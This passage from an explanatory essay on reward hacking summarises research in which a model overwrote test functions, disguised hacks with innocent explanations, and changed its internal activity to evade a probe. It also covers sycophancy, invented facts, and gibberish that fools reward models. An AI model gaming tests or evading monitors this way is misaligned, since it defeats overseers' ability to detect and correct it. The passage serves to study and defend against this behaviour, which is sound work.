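Developers can also use a judge during training that subtracts points when it suspects reward hacking. This could narrow the influence path as well, since the judge can penalise tampering. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried such a judge in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a small language model that could cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the function that ran the tests.

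Simple arithmetic suggests that even an imperfect judge should work. A successful hack earned 3.5 points. If a judge is right 90% of the time and subtracts 3 points whenever it suspects a hack, hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned 1.25 points on average, even after false alarms. The researchers simulated such a judge that made random mistakes, and it suppressed hacking better than their real judges.

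The real judges' mistakes weren't random, and the policy learned to exploit them. It still hacked in most runs with a simple penalty, and it began adding explanations that made the hacks look innocent. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. Three other AI judges not used in training also became less accurate on these answers.

The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. The policy first found hacks that the probe missed, and later changed its internal activity so that the probe stopped recognising hacks. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more but also increased the incentive to evade detection. Some penalties grew with the monitor's suspicion score, and with the strongest of these, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote only incorrect programs.

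Wong and colleagues improved the design by using a more capable judge, having it flag answers on weaker suspicion, and replacing some hard problems with easier ones so that honest work earned reward more often. In a medical chat task, these changes cut sycophantic hacking by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. In a biography-writing task, where the original judge had made no difference, they cut invented facts by 86 points. Discarding the answers that a probe flagged, instead of penalising them, kept the policy from learning to disguise its internal activity, but improved probes barely helped with the biographies.

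These results partly support Farquhar and colleagues' warning against training on a monitor's verdicts. The penalty gives the policy one more evaluator to satisfy, and a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. But the successful runs show that evasion isn't inevitable, at least for a small model and a known loophole.

### Features nobody listed

Correcting a reward model for one feature can shift optimisation to another. Suppose that approval in the report-writing example is really *w* + 2*p* + 1.5*f*, where *f* is hours spent choosing flattering comparisons, and that the developers have not identified *f*. If they remove presentation from the reward, the optimiser switches all six hours to flattering comparisons and scores 9 points, while the outcome stays at 0.

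Reward models may have many such features, including some that no person would find persuasive. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used optimisation to find meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored above good answers from GPT-5.

Even a reward model with no such weaknesses would reflect what its raters believe. A matched pair can correct the model only if someone knows which answer is better. Raters who see nothing wrong with dropping the worst patients from a trial will label the tidier report that omits them as the sound one.
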